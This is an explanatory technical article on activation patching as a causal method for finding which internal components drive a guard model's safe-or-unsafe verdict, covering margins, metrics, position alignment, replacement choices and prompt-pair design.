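# Activation patching as a causal test of what drives a guard model's verdict

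## Guard models and the readings taken of their activations

In activation patching, a researcher runs a neural network on two inputs, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the copied state had some causal influence on the output, at least for that pair of inputs.

Guard models are language models that label a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe, or as violating a policy. Companies use them to filter what users send to chatbots and what the chatbots return. A wrong verdict blocks a harmless user or lets harmful text through, so it matters whether a guard flags a prompt because of what the user requests or because of a word in it, and activation patching is one way to test this.

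Guards are so far poor at identifying the evidence for their verdicts. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 guards on prompts, reasoning traces and final responses, and asked each to quote the passage behind its verdict. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which gave the best quotations, scored an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 88.27% when judging prompts, but its quotations matched the annotated evidence with a token-level F1 of 11.68%. Some of that gap may come from disagreement about where a passage begins and ends. Even a perfect quotation would be more output text, so it would not show the computation that led to the verdict.

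### What a guard takes in and returns

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B to treat moderation as an instruction-following task. The input contains a numbered list of forbidden categories with plain descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the required output format. The model first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token (the unit of text a model reads and writes), and the probability of that token is also used as a score. If the output is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories.

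For some of Llama Guard's training examples, the team deleted the violated categories from the list above the conversation and changed the correct label to "safe". This matters for anyone who looks inside the model, because the same conversation can be safe or unsafe depending on the list, and a model that only spotted dangerous words would get these examples wrong. Llama Guard is still the simplest case to reason about, although it is weak by current standards. On prompts, Wu and colleagues measured an F1 of 39.91% for Llama Guard and 88.43% for the 8B version of Qwen3Guard.

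Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) put one policy in each question and trained the model to answer with the token "Yes" (a violation) or "No". An overall verdict uses the highest probability across harm types.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two designs. The generative version writes a label (safe, controversial or unsafe), a harm category and, for responses, whether the chatbot refused. Users have to extract the label from this text; *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, used pattern matching to do so. The streaming version writes no text. Small classifiers on top of its final layer, known as classification heads, score the user's prompt once at its end and the chatbot's response at every token.

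Reasoning guards write text before giving a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that take a policy and some content and return a conclusion with their reasoning. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the developer puts the policy in the system message and the content in the user message. The model writes in a reasoning channel, at low, medium or high effort, and then gives its label in a separate output channel. The developer chooses the label's form, such as a bare 0 or 1.

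Few published patching studies use dedicated guards like these. Many use a general model with a classification prompt, a setup the ShieldGemma team also used when it gave GPT-4 ShieldGemma's prompts and measured the probability of the first token. Others study a chat model's refusals, where the model declines to help and produces no label. A component that drives a refusal may have no part in a guard's label, so findings about refusals may not apply to guards. Whether a model counts as a guard also depends on how it is used. In its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), OpenAI recommends the safeguard models for classification and not for conversation with end users, but tests them in chat settings because anyone can download them and use them that way.

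### The parts of a transformer

All of these guards are transformers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a transformer splits text into tokens, often several to a word (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum"), turns each token into a vector, and refines these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds its output to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. An activation is any internal value the model computes during a run, including these vectors.

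Each layer contains two sorts of component. Attention heads move information between positions: a head at one position assigns weights to itself and the earlier positions, and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there to its own position's stream. Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time. For layer l and position i,

h(l+1, i) = h(l, i) + attention output + feed-forward output.

After the last layer, a step called the unembedding turns the state at a position into one number per vocabulary token. These numbers are the logits, and a softmax converts them into probabilities for the next token.

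The state at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, so the order of a guard's prompt limits where the model can compare the text with the policy. Llama Guard's input puts the policy before the conversation, so the state at the word "bomb" can already depend on which categories the policy forbids. ShieldGemma's prompt puts the user's text before the safety principle, so the states at the user's words are the same whichever principle follows, and any comparison has to happen at later positions. A search for where the guard decides is therefore likely to give different results for the two models.

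### The verdict margin

The readout position is the token position whose final state produces the verdict. For Llama Guard it is the last token of the input, because the state there yields the first output token. The verdict margin, written m, is the logit of the unsafe answer minus the logit of the safe answer at that position:

m = logit(unsafe) − logit(safe).

Each logit is the dot product of the normalized final state with a fixed vector for that token. The margin m therefore measures how far this state extends along one direction, the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" vectors. A component can change m only by moving the state along that direction, either directly or through later components that read its output.

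The formula for ShieldGemma's violation probability shows how the margin relates to the score a user sees. With LL for the log-likelihood of a token, it is

p = [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α] / [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α].

A log-likelihood is a logit minus a normalizing term that all tokens share, so the term cancels in the difference. With α = 0 and T = 1, which the team used in its evaluation, the formula reduces to p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). A margin of 0 gives a probability of one half. A larger T flattens the curve, and a positive α pulls every probability towards one half.

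The margin is more useful than the label or the probability for measuring small effects. An intervention that lowers the margin m from 8 to 5 removes three eighths of it, but the label stays "unsafe" and the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9933.

The definition needs some adjustment for each guard.

| Guard | Logits that m compares | Readout position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | "unsafe" and "safe" | last token of the input |
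| ShieldGemma | "Yes" and "No", once per policy | last token of the input |
| Qwen3Guard, generative | "unsafe" and "safe" | the token just before the label |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | the unsafe and safe classes of a classification head | end of the prompt; every token of a response |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | "1" and "0", if the policy asks for them | the token just before the label, after the reasoning |

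Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode counts as safe. A drop in m could therefore mean that the verdict moved to either "safe" or "controversial", so a study of this guard should record all three logits.

### Five readings and what they leave open

A reading is any measurement that observes activations, attention, gradients or routing without changing the model's computation to test an effect. Five are common.

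- The logit lens applies the unembedding to the state at an intermediate layer, and gives the tokens the model would predict if the computation stopped there.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on stored activations. Its accuracy measures how well those activations separate, say, harmful prompts from benign ones.
- An attention map shows the weight that a head at one position places on each position it can draw on.
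- Gradient saliency is the rate at which m would change under a very small change to an activation or an input token.
- A routing count applies to models whose layers hold several parallel feed-forward blocks (experts) and a function (the router) that selects and weights some of them for each token. It tallies how often the router picks each expert on harmful and on benign text.

Any of these can flag a component, meaning a layer, position, head or expert that varies with the verdict. A flagged component does not necessarily help produce the verdict, as a small invented example shows.

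The Qwen Team generated training pairs like "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" so that its guard would not learn to treat a verb like "make" as unsafe. Suppose that in some guard, head A writes 5 into one coordinate of the residual stream when the prompt contains "bomb", and 0 otherwise. Head B writes b = 3 into another coordinate when the prompt asks for help with a weapon, and b = 0 otherwise. Later layers use only B's coordinate, and the margin is m = 2b − 3, so m is +3 for the bomb prompt and −3 for the cake prompt.

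If a researcher replaces head B's output in the bomb run with its output from the cake run, m changes from +3 to −3. The same replacement on head A leaves m at +3, because nothing downstream uses A's output. A still looks like the cause from its attention map, which has nearly all its weight on "bomb", and from a probe on its output, which separates the harmful prompts from the benign ones without error and by a wider gap than a probe on B.

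Gradient saliency would have correctly ruled out head A here, since the derivative of m with respect to A's output is zero. Saliency fails in other ways, mostly because it describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing an activation is a large change. The logit lens can also mislead. Lincroft and colleagues note that a token that ranks first at layer 10 may disappear when later layers overwrite it.

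Real guards probably contain many heads like A, because a guard starts out as a general language model, and many of its heads learned to track words for purposes unrelated to moderation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a probe can find information that plays no causal role, using a small network constructed to have this property. According to the paper, attribution methods, which include gradient saliency, do measure something causal but reduce a component's role to one number.

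### From observing to setting

The swap sets head A's output, whereas a reading only records it across many prompts to see what else varies with it. The word "bomb" causes A's output and also, through B, the verdict, so the two vary together although neither causes the other. The swap forces a value on A while leaving the prompt and everything upstream unchanged, so if m then changes, the change must have come through A. Readings are still useful because a large guard has far too many components to test blindly. It is safest to treat each component they flag as a hypothesis and test it by setting its value.

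The idea came to language model research from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In the standard example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin, which is the intermediate variable, also affects the disease. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. They studied gender bias in GPT-2 and other general language models. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1, and they called this proportional change the total effect. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the sentence about the nurse and set only that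 neuron to the value it had taken in the sentence about the man, which is an activation patch. Researchers can run the same sentence through a model under any intervention, whereas a medical trial cannot give one patient both the drug and the placebo under the same conditions. The team found that much of the bias passed through relatively few components.

Geiger and colleagues used the same operation, which they called an interchange intervention, to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. (The theory paper *Causal Abstraction* (2023) credits the operation to their work of 2020 and 2021.) In their example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that some location in it holds the sum of the first two. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the state at that location with the state from a run on (4, 5, 6), the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.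 Any other answer counts against the hypothesis. This test is stricter than checking whether a component affects the output, because the hypothesis has to predict the exact output after the swap.

Causal tracing, from Meng and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), replaced the second prompt with noise. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes the method's three runs. The first is a clean run on a factual prompt, and the second adds noise to the tokens that name the subject. The third repeats the noisy run but restores the state at one layer and token from the clean run. If the probability of the right answer recovers, that state carried information needed to produce the answer.

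These founding studies worked on general language models or on models for other tasks, not on guards. Patching has since become routine. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting cues in program code, lists it among the field's standard tools. The paper also repeats warnings that came with wider use. Results depend on the prompts, the size of the piece replaced and the measure of the effect, and they are evidence of a causal contribution under one specified setup, not a full account of the model's algorithm. A claim that a head drives a guard's verdict therefore needs to come with the prompts, the replacement and the change in m that support it.

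## How an activation is patched and its effect measured

A patching experiment needs two prompts that a guard labels differently, such as the Qwen Team's pair "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". To test whether the state at some layer and position helps produce the unsafe verdict on the bomb prompt, a researcher copies the activation at that location from the cake prompt's run (the source run) into the bomb prompt's run (the base run). This is a benign-into-harmful patch. Swapping the two prompts gives a harmful-into-benign patch.

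### The procedure

1. Run the guard on the base prompt, and store its activations and its margin m.
2. Run the guard on the source prompt and store the same things.
3. Run the guard on the base prompt again, but overwrite the activation at the chosen layer and position with the one stored from the source run.
4. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual, and read m at the readout position.

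To search a model, the researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 for every location of interest. For residual-stream states in the benign-into-harmful direction, the whole search looks like this:

```
base_m,   base_store   = run(guard, harmful_prompt)
source_m, source_store = run(guard, benign_prompt)

for layer in layers:
    for pos in positions:
        # check: a run's own activation must change nothing
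        same_m = run(guard, harmful_prompt,
                     overwrite = {(layer, pos): base_store[layer, pos]})
        assert same_m == base_m

        patched_m = run(guard, harmful_prompt,
                        overwrite = {(layer, pos): source_store[layer, pos]})
        recovery[layer, pos] = (base_m - patched_m) / (base_m - source_m)
```

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same procedure but uses the term "destination" for the base run. Some papers call the operation resample ablation.

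Step 4 makes this a causal test. Suppose the researcher overwrites the state at layer 10, position 6. Layer 11 then computes its state at position 6 from the pasted one, and attention heads can carry the change to later positions, including the readout position. Apart from the pasted state, everything in the first ten layers and at positions 1 to 5 stays the same. The change in m is the total effect of the swap along every route from that location to the verdict.

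Pasting in the residual-stream state at one position tests everything that earlier layers have written there, whereas pasting in one head's output tests only that head. In many current models, several heads share the same keys and values, the vectors that determine what a head reads at each position, so patching a shared vector would alter several heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, a 2026 study of general language models, avoids this by overwriting each head's own output just before the matrix that maps it into the residual stream.

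A patch can also be partial. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) patched in a mixture of (1 − ε) times the base state plus ε times the source state, with ε at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They asked three general vision-language models, not dedicated guards, to classify an image and a prompt as safe or unsafe. Larger values of ε generally had larger effects, which is some evidence that the full swap did not work by suddenly disrupting the model.

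The check in the pseudocode pastes a run's own activation back into it. If m changes, the code is probably reading the activation at one point and writing it at another, for example before and after a normalization step, or padding has shifted the positions in a batch. Different batch sizes can also cause tiny numerical differences, so the check may need a small tolerance. When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues ran inputs one at a time without padding, though, the safe probabilities from separate state-extraction runs matched the patching baselines exactly on all 57 text pairs.

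Code that never changes an activation would also pass this check, so the code needs a second test in which the patch must have an effect. Pasting in the source run's state at the readout position after the last layer must reproduce the source run's margin. The architecture guarantees this result, so the test checks the code rather than the guard.

### Recovery

A change in m is hard to compare across prompt pairs, because some pairs start much further apart than others. Recovery divides the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs. For a benign-into-harmful patch,

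recovery = (m_harmful − m_patched) / (m_harmful − m_benign),

and for a harmful-into-benign patch,

recovery = (m_patched − m_benign) / (m_harmful − m_benign).

Both are 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if the patched run reaches the source run's margin. Recovery above 1 means the patch overshot that margin, and negative recovery means it pushed the margin away from the source run's.

Suppose the bomb prompt has a margin of +4.0 and the cake prompt has a margin of −3.0. The researcher pastes a state from the cake run into the bomb run, and the margin falls to +1.2. The recovery is (4.0 − 1.2) / (4.0 + 3.0) = 2.8 / 7.0 = 0.40. The guard still outputs "unsafe", even though the patch closed two fifths of the gap between the two margins.

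Recovery becomes unstable when the gap is small. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues kept only pairs for which the model gave the intended verdict on both inputs, with a probability gap of more than 10⁻⁸. A pair with safe probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 would pass, and a shift of 0.02 would count as full recovery. It seems safer to require a much larger gap in m, or to divide the average change by the average gap. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found a related problem with a metric from earlier work on arithmetic. The metric divided the change in the right answer's probability by that probability before the patch, which was usually tiny, so it greatly exaggerated the differences between layers.

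Filtering also limits which cases the average covers. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues dropped pairs that the model misjudged and pairs whose tokens did not line up, which left 36, 32 and 26 of the 57 text pairs for their three models. The results therefore describe how these models reach correct verdicts, and the models may reach incorrect ones differently.

Low recovery is also ambiguous evidence. Lincroft and colleagues interpret an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was somewhere else, but Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues point out that the information may have been spread over several positions, so that no single patch could shift the verdict by much.

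### Margin, probability or flip rate

The same patch can look large or small depending on the metric. For the pair above, this table shows the effect under each metric that several patched margins in the bomb run would give. The probability column applies the recovery formula to the probability of "unsafe", 1/(1 + exp(−m)).

| Patched margin | Recovery from margin | Recovery from probability | Verdict |
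|---|---|---|---|
| +5.0 | −0.14 | −0.01 | unsafe |
| +4.0 (no effect) | 0.00 | 0.00 | unsafe |
| +1.2 | 0.40 | 0.23 | unsafe |
| 0.0 | 0.57 | 0.52 | tie |
| −1.6 | 0.80 | 0.87 | safe |
| −3.0 (full effect) | 1.00 | 1.00 | safe |

The patch from the example closes 0.40 of the margin gap but only about 0.23 of the probability gap, because it lowers the probability from 0.982 to 0.769 and the full gap extends to 0.047. Lowering the margin by another 2.8, from +1.2 to −1.6, closes a further 0.64 of the probability gap. Two heads that each lower the margin by 2.8 would therefore get very different probability scores depending on which one the researcher patched first.

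Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because, apart from a normalization step, whatever a component writes to the residual stream adds a fixed amount to it. They estimate that raising one logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Components that work against the verdict are also hard to detect from probability. Suppose a head in the bomb run pushes the verdict toward "safe", so replacing its output raises the margin from +4.0 to +5.0. The effect measured by the margin is clearly negative (−0.14), but the probability barely rises because it is already close to 1.

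Zhang and Nanda found this blind spot in GPT-2 small, a general language model. They used sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier work had identified two heads that make the model less likely to predict the right name. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", ran the altered sentence, and restored one head at a time from the original run. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads. They detected both opposing heads using the logit difference, but only one using probability.

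The probability metric missed the head because the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the altered run. No patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average, and detection required a fall of 0.027. Patching that head lowered it by 0.022. When the team replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005. The probability metric then detected neither head, but the logit difference still detected both.

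The metric also affected how important each token seemed. On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda patched feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL and added up the effects over all layers. The effects at the last token of the subject were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda generally advise against using probability as the metric. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues cite them for their metric and normalization, but compute recovery from the safe probability, normalized over the two answer tokens. This probably makes some of their transitions look more abrupt than they are. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, on pairs that differ in the image, mean recovery from patches at the final token rose from 0.086 to 0.513 in a single layer. For a pair with margins of +4.0 and −3.0, those values would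 correspond to margin recoveries of 0.25 and 0.57, which is a smaller rise.

A third option is the flip rate, the share of prompt pairs for which the patch changes the label. It measures what a user of the guard would notice, and Heimersheim and Nanda consider such all-or-nothing metrics suitable for confirming a finished hypothesis. They work badly when searching for the heads that matter. If patching either of two heads lowers a margin of +4.0 by 2.8, neither patch alone flips the verdict, and a researcher who patches one head at a time would conclude that both are irrelevant. On a prompt with a margin of +2.0, the same 2.8 drop from either patch would flip the verdict.

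Flip rates are also hard to compare between the two directions. The harmful run at +4.0 must shift by more than 4 to flip, and the benign run at −3.0 by more than 3, so a shift of 3.5 flips only the benign run. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) studied a language model that detects vulnerabilities in program code, and pasted the average activation of safe samples into vulnerable ones. It reports an asymmetry between the two directions and interprets this as a robust internal prior for "safe". That may be correct, but flip rates would also differ if one class had unpatched margins closer to zero, so supporting this interpretation also requires the margins.

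The margin can also mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model tends to pull all its logits closer together. In the example, a margin of 0 counts as a recovery of 0.57, even if the guard can no longer tell "safe" from "unsafe" or would no longer output either word. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend looking at the individual answers too. For a guard, this means recording both logits and the total probability of the permitted labels. If that total falls sharply, the recovery figure is weak evidence about moderation.

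### Lining up the positions

Patching at position 12 relies on that position having the same role in both runs. If "bomb" is one token and its benign counterpart is three, every later token shifts by two places, and the patch may overwrite the activation of a punctuation mark with that of a word from the user's request. The margin could well change, but the cause would be hard to identify.

The cleanest solution is to use only pairs of equal length. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues wrote text pairs that differ in a single item, such as "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?", shown with an image of a railing at the edge of a drop. They put each pair through the model's full preprocessing, including the chat template, and kept it for patching only if the two sequences were the same length and differed at exactly one token. The researcher has to repeat this check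 for every guard because each model family splits words into tokens differently.

When the two prompts differ in length, the researcher can match positions by role. Guards usually wrap the user's text in a fixed template, so the tokens after the user's text line up when counted from the end, and the readout position always has a counterpart. Within the changed phrase, the last token is often a reasonable match, since its state can draw on the whole phrase. If the guard writes text before its label, the two runs may write different text, so the researcher has to use the same text in both runs or match the positions just before the label.

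In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) worked on the related problem of averaging results over many examples of different lengths. They label spans of tokens by meaning, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They score the model's connections at the actual positions, add up the scores within each span, and average over examples. A language model can write and apply these labels, with results comparable to those from labels designed by people. Even with these labels, the two prompts in a pair must line up before a state from one can be pasted into the other.

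Ignoring positions and giving each component a single total avoids the problem but can misrank components, as Haklay and colleagues show. If a component has a strong positive effect at one position and a strong negative effect at another, the total can be close to zero. Small effects at many positions can also add up to a larger total than a single large effect. They measured cancellation on the sentences about John and Mary in GPT-2 small by ranking the connections between components with and without it. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% for lists made by the same method on different subsets of the data. A guard's template makes such differences between positions likely, because a head may do one thing at the policy and another at the request.

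Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that paired replacement relies on prompts that share nearly all their tokens, and that suitable pairs may not exist for more general behaviour. This problem often arises with the prompts a guard model receives in use. A long jailbreak and an ordinary question share almost no tokens outside the template, so a researcher can compare them at the template's tokens but not word by word.

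### Positions where a patch cannot have any effect

In a causal decoder, patching any position before the first token that differs between the two prompts gives a recovery of exactly 0. The tokens before that point are the same in both runs, so their embeddings are too. If the states at these positions are the same after layer l, they are also the same after layer l + 1, because each new state depends only on states at the same or earlier positions. By induction, they are the same after every layer, so a patch there replaces a vector with an identical one and leaves the output unchanged.

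Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues skip these positions for this reason. Patching them is still a useful test of the code, since a nonzero recovery before position d means there is a misalignment or some other bug.

If a researcher compares two conversations under the same policy in Llama Guard, all patches at the policy's tokens give 0, because the policy comes before the conversation and is the same in both runs. These zeros don't show that the guard ignores its policy. To test the policy's influence, the researcher has to keep the conversation fixed and change the policy, for example by replacing the category the conversation violates with another of the same length. Patches at the conversation's tokens can then have an effect too.

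ShieldGemma's prompt has the opposite order, so if only the principle changes, only patches from the principle onwards can have any effect.

This rule does not hold for bidirectional encoders such as BERT, where each position also attends to later ones. The embeddings before the first difference still match, but after one attention layer the states there can differ, and patching them can change the verdict. Vision-language models may contain both kinds of network. In the study by Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues, the vision encoder could spread a local edit to parts of the image outside the edited region, and many of the image pairs already differed slightly there. Identical words after the image could also have different states, because those states depend on the image.

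### What to paste

So far the pasted activation has come from a matched prompt. Researchers also use other values, and these do not all test the same thing.

| Replacement | What goes in |
|---|---|
| Paired | the activation from a matched prompt with the other verdict |
| Resampled | the activation from a randomly chosen prompt |
| Mean | the average activation over a set of prompts |
| Zero | a vector of zeros |
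| Optimal | the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least |
| Noise | the original value plus random noise |

Recovery can differ widely depending on how the activation is patched. Suppose a head writes b = 5 when a prompt asks for help with a weapon and b = 2 otherwise, and the margin is m = 2b − 7. The margin is then +3 for the bomb prompt and −3 for the cake prompt. Replacing b in the bomb run with the cake prompt's value, 2, gives m = −3 and a recovery of 1. Replacing it with 3.5, the mean over an equal mix of harmful and benign prompts, gives m = 0 and a recovery of 0.5. Replacing it with zero gives m = −7 and a recovery of 1.67. Adding noise that averages to zero leaves the average margin at +3, so the mean recovery is 0.

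All of these numbers are calculated correctly. The paired value tests what would happen if the head responded as it does to the cake prompt. Zero tests a value that this head never produces, and later layers of a real guard might respond to it unpredictably. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. That study used zero replacement for its main experiments on general language models, then repeated them with mean replacement to see whether the findings held.

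Li and Janson divide the damage from a replacement into deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the model needed, while spoofing inserts misleading information, which either fits some other input or contradicts the rest of the computation. Their optimal replacement is a constant, so it removes all the component's information about the input, and they choose the constant that does the least further harm. For the median component, on the sentences about John and Mary in GPT-2 small, optimal replacement had 11.1% of the effect of zero replacement and 33.0% of the effect of mean replacement. They attribute the rest of the zero and mean effects to spoofing. When they ranked components by importance, the ranking from zero replacement had a correlation of 0.590 with the ranking from paired replacement, compared with 0.825 for mean replacement and 0.907 for optimal replacement.

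Someone who asks what separates the bomb prompt from the cake prompt wants to change only that difference, so deletion may not be the right test for a guard. Zeroing a state also removes information that both runs share, such as the prompt's language and the need to answer with a label. A paired patch leaves most of this information in place, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for that reason, provided the two prompts do not differ in other ways that matter.

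Zero and mean replacement have the advantage of needing no matched prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score chatbot responses, offers zero replacement for when no contrasting pair is available, but warns that it produces unusual activations. For mean replacement, the choice of prompts to average over matters as much as the choice of method. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which studies refusals by vision-language models rather than guard verdicts, averages each neuron's activation over safe queries only. In the example above, a mean over benign prompts would give 2, the same as the paired value, while the mixed mean gives half the effect.

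Adding noise has the weakest record of the methods for corrupting a prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared causal tracing, which adds noise to the important tokens, with swapping those tokens for similar ones. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the effect of feed-forward patches around layer 16, while token replacement hardly showed one. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored at once. Noise does not always exaggerate the effect, since token replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper on addition and subtraction in GPT-J. On a task where the model has to complete a date range with a later year, the two methods mostly singled out different attention heads.

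Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's normal workings, so they looked at three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. On normal sentences, these heads put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. With noise on the second "John", they put 0.26 on "Mary", the right name, and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention gave a recovery of 1.04 after token replacement but only 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but they recommend token replacement wherever the tokens can be aligned.

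For a guard, adding noise to a harmful prompt also doesn't make it benign. The noised prompt's margin may stay well above zero, which leaves only a small gap between the clean and noised margins to divide by. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the amount of noise must be chosen carefully, because with slightly less a model may still get the right answer.

Even with token replacement, the results depend on which tokens are replaced. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they detected one of the three name-copying heads. When they instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names, they detected all three using the logit difference. Patching traces the effects of whatever differs between the prompts, so one prompt pair rarely reveals every component involved. Their experiments used general models of up to 6 billion parameters and patched only from the clean run into the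 corrupted one. It is unclear how closely the numbers would carry over to a dedicated guard model.

### The cost of a full sweep

Each location needs its own forward pass. For a model with H layers and a pair of L-token prompts that first differ at position d, a sweep over residual-stream states takes H × (L − d + 1) patched runs in each direction, plus the two unpatched runs. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used both directions and four strengths, which takes 2 × 4 × H × (L − d + 1) patched runs per pair. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, that is 512 patched runs per token position.

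Llama Guard is smaller, with 32 layers of 32 heads each. Suppose its prompt has 460 tokens and the first 400, which contain the policy, are the same in both runs. The identical-prefix rule leaves the last 60 positions to patch.

| What the sweep patches | Patched runs per pair and direction | For 100 pairs in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| residual stream, by layer and position | 1,920 | 384,000 |
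| each head, at all 60 positions together | 1,024 | 204,800 |
| each head, at each position separately | 61,440 | 12,288,000 |

Without the rule, the residual-stream sweep would need 14,720 runs per pair and direction, and 12,800 of them could not have any effect. The researcher can also shorten each run by resuming from stored states, because a patch after layer 20, for example, leaves the first 20 layers unchanged. This roughly halves the computation for a sweep spread evenly over the layers.

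Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse patches, such as residual-stream states, and moving to individual heads only where those patches have an effect. Patching several adjacent layers together is another shortcut, but it changes the result. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL and compared the peak effect with the sum of the single-layer effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect in probability, as earlier work had done, the joint patch gave 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum, respectively. A window's effect should therefore be attributed to the whole window rather than to its middle layer. For sweeps that are still too large, researchers estimate the effects from gradients and patch only the highest-scoring components.

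## Choosing prompt pairs and control patches

Patching can only show the effect of what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". If the source prompt is the same phrase in Italian, patching finds where the model represents the language. If it is "The Louvre is in", patching finds where the model represents the landmark. Neither patch will find components that handle what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a place. For a guard model, the benign prompt paired with a harmful one therefore determines which explanations of the verdict an experiment can test.

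### Three benign partners for one harmful prompt

Suppose the harmful prompt is "How can I kill a person?" and the verdict of an invented guard depends on three heads, each of which writes 1 or 0 at the readout position. Head W writes 1 if the prompt contains "kill", head T if the topic is violence against people, and head I if the user wants help causing harm. The margin is m = 2w + t + 4i − 4, which is +3 for the harmful prompt. The table shows the recovery from replacing one head's output in the harmful run with its output from each partner's run.

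| Benign partner | What changes | Partner's m | W | T | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How can I paint a fence?" | word, topic and intent | −4 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| "How can I kill a process?" | topic and intent | −2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| "How can I stop someone who wants to kill a person?" | intent | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The fence question supports the weakest conclusion. A positive result shows that a head responds to some difference between a request for help with murder and a question about painting, which could be the word, the topic or the request. The fence question is still useful for a first search because it finds all three heads.

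Both prompts in the "kill a process" pair contain the alarming word, so a positive result shows that the head does more than detect "kill". The head may still not track what the user is asking for, because changing "person" to "process" also changes the topic, and a head that responds to any mention of a person could have the same effect. The researcher can check this by making the same substitution in a harmless question, such as changing "How can I describe a person?" to "How can I describe a process?". If the patch moves m just as much there, the effect has nothing to do with killing.

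The third partner keeps both the word and the topic, so a positive result is the best evidence of the three that the guard responds to intent. But expressing the benign purpose takes extra words, and a head might respond to a phrase like "stop someone" whatever the purpose. It therefore helps to use several partners with different wording.

A head that scores zero in this table can still affect the margin. Head W scores zero with two of the partners, but it adds 2 to the margin of every prompt that contains "kill". To measure this effect, the researcher needs a pair in which only that word changes, such as "How can I kill a process?" (m = −2) and "How can I stop a process?" (m = −4). W accounts for the whole difference between them. Both prompts are benign, so it makes more sense to report the change in m than a recovery.

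Recoveries from different kinds of pair are also not comparable. Head I's recovery rises from 0.57 to 1.00 down the table, although replacing its output lowers m by 4 every time. An average over several kinds of pair therefore depends partly on how many of each kind the study included.

### Pairs from published datasets

The pairs in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) mix changes of topic with changes of purpose. A language model rewrote harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset as harmless ones with the same syntax. Replacing a bomb with a cake changes the topic, while replacing a script that exploits software vulnerabilities with one that identifies them changes only the purpose. Keeping the syntax parallel also produced the odd phrase "dessert device", so a component that responds to unusual text could appear to respond to harm.

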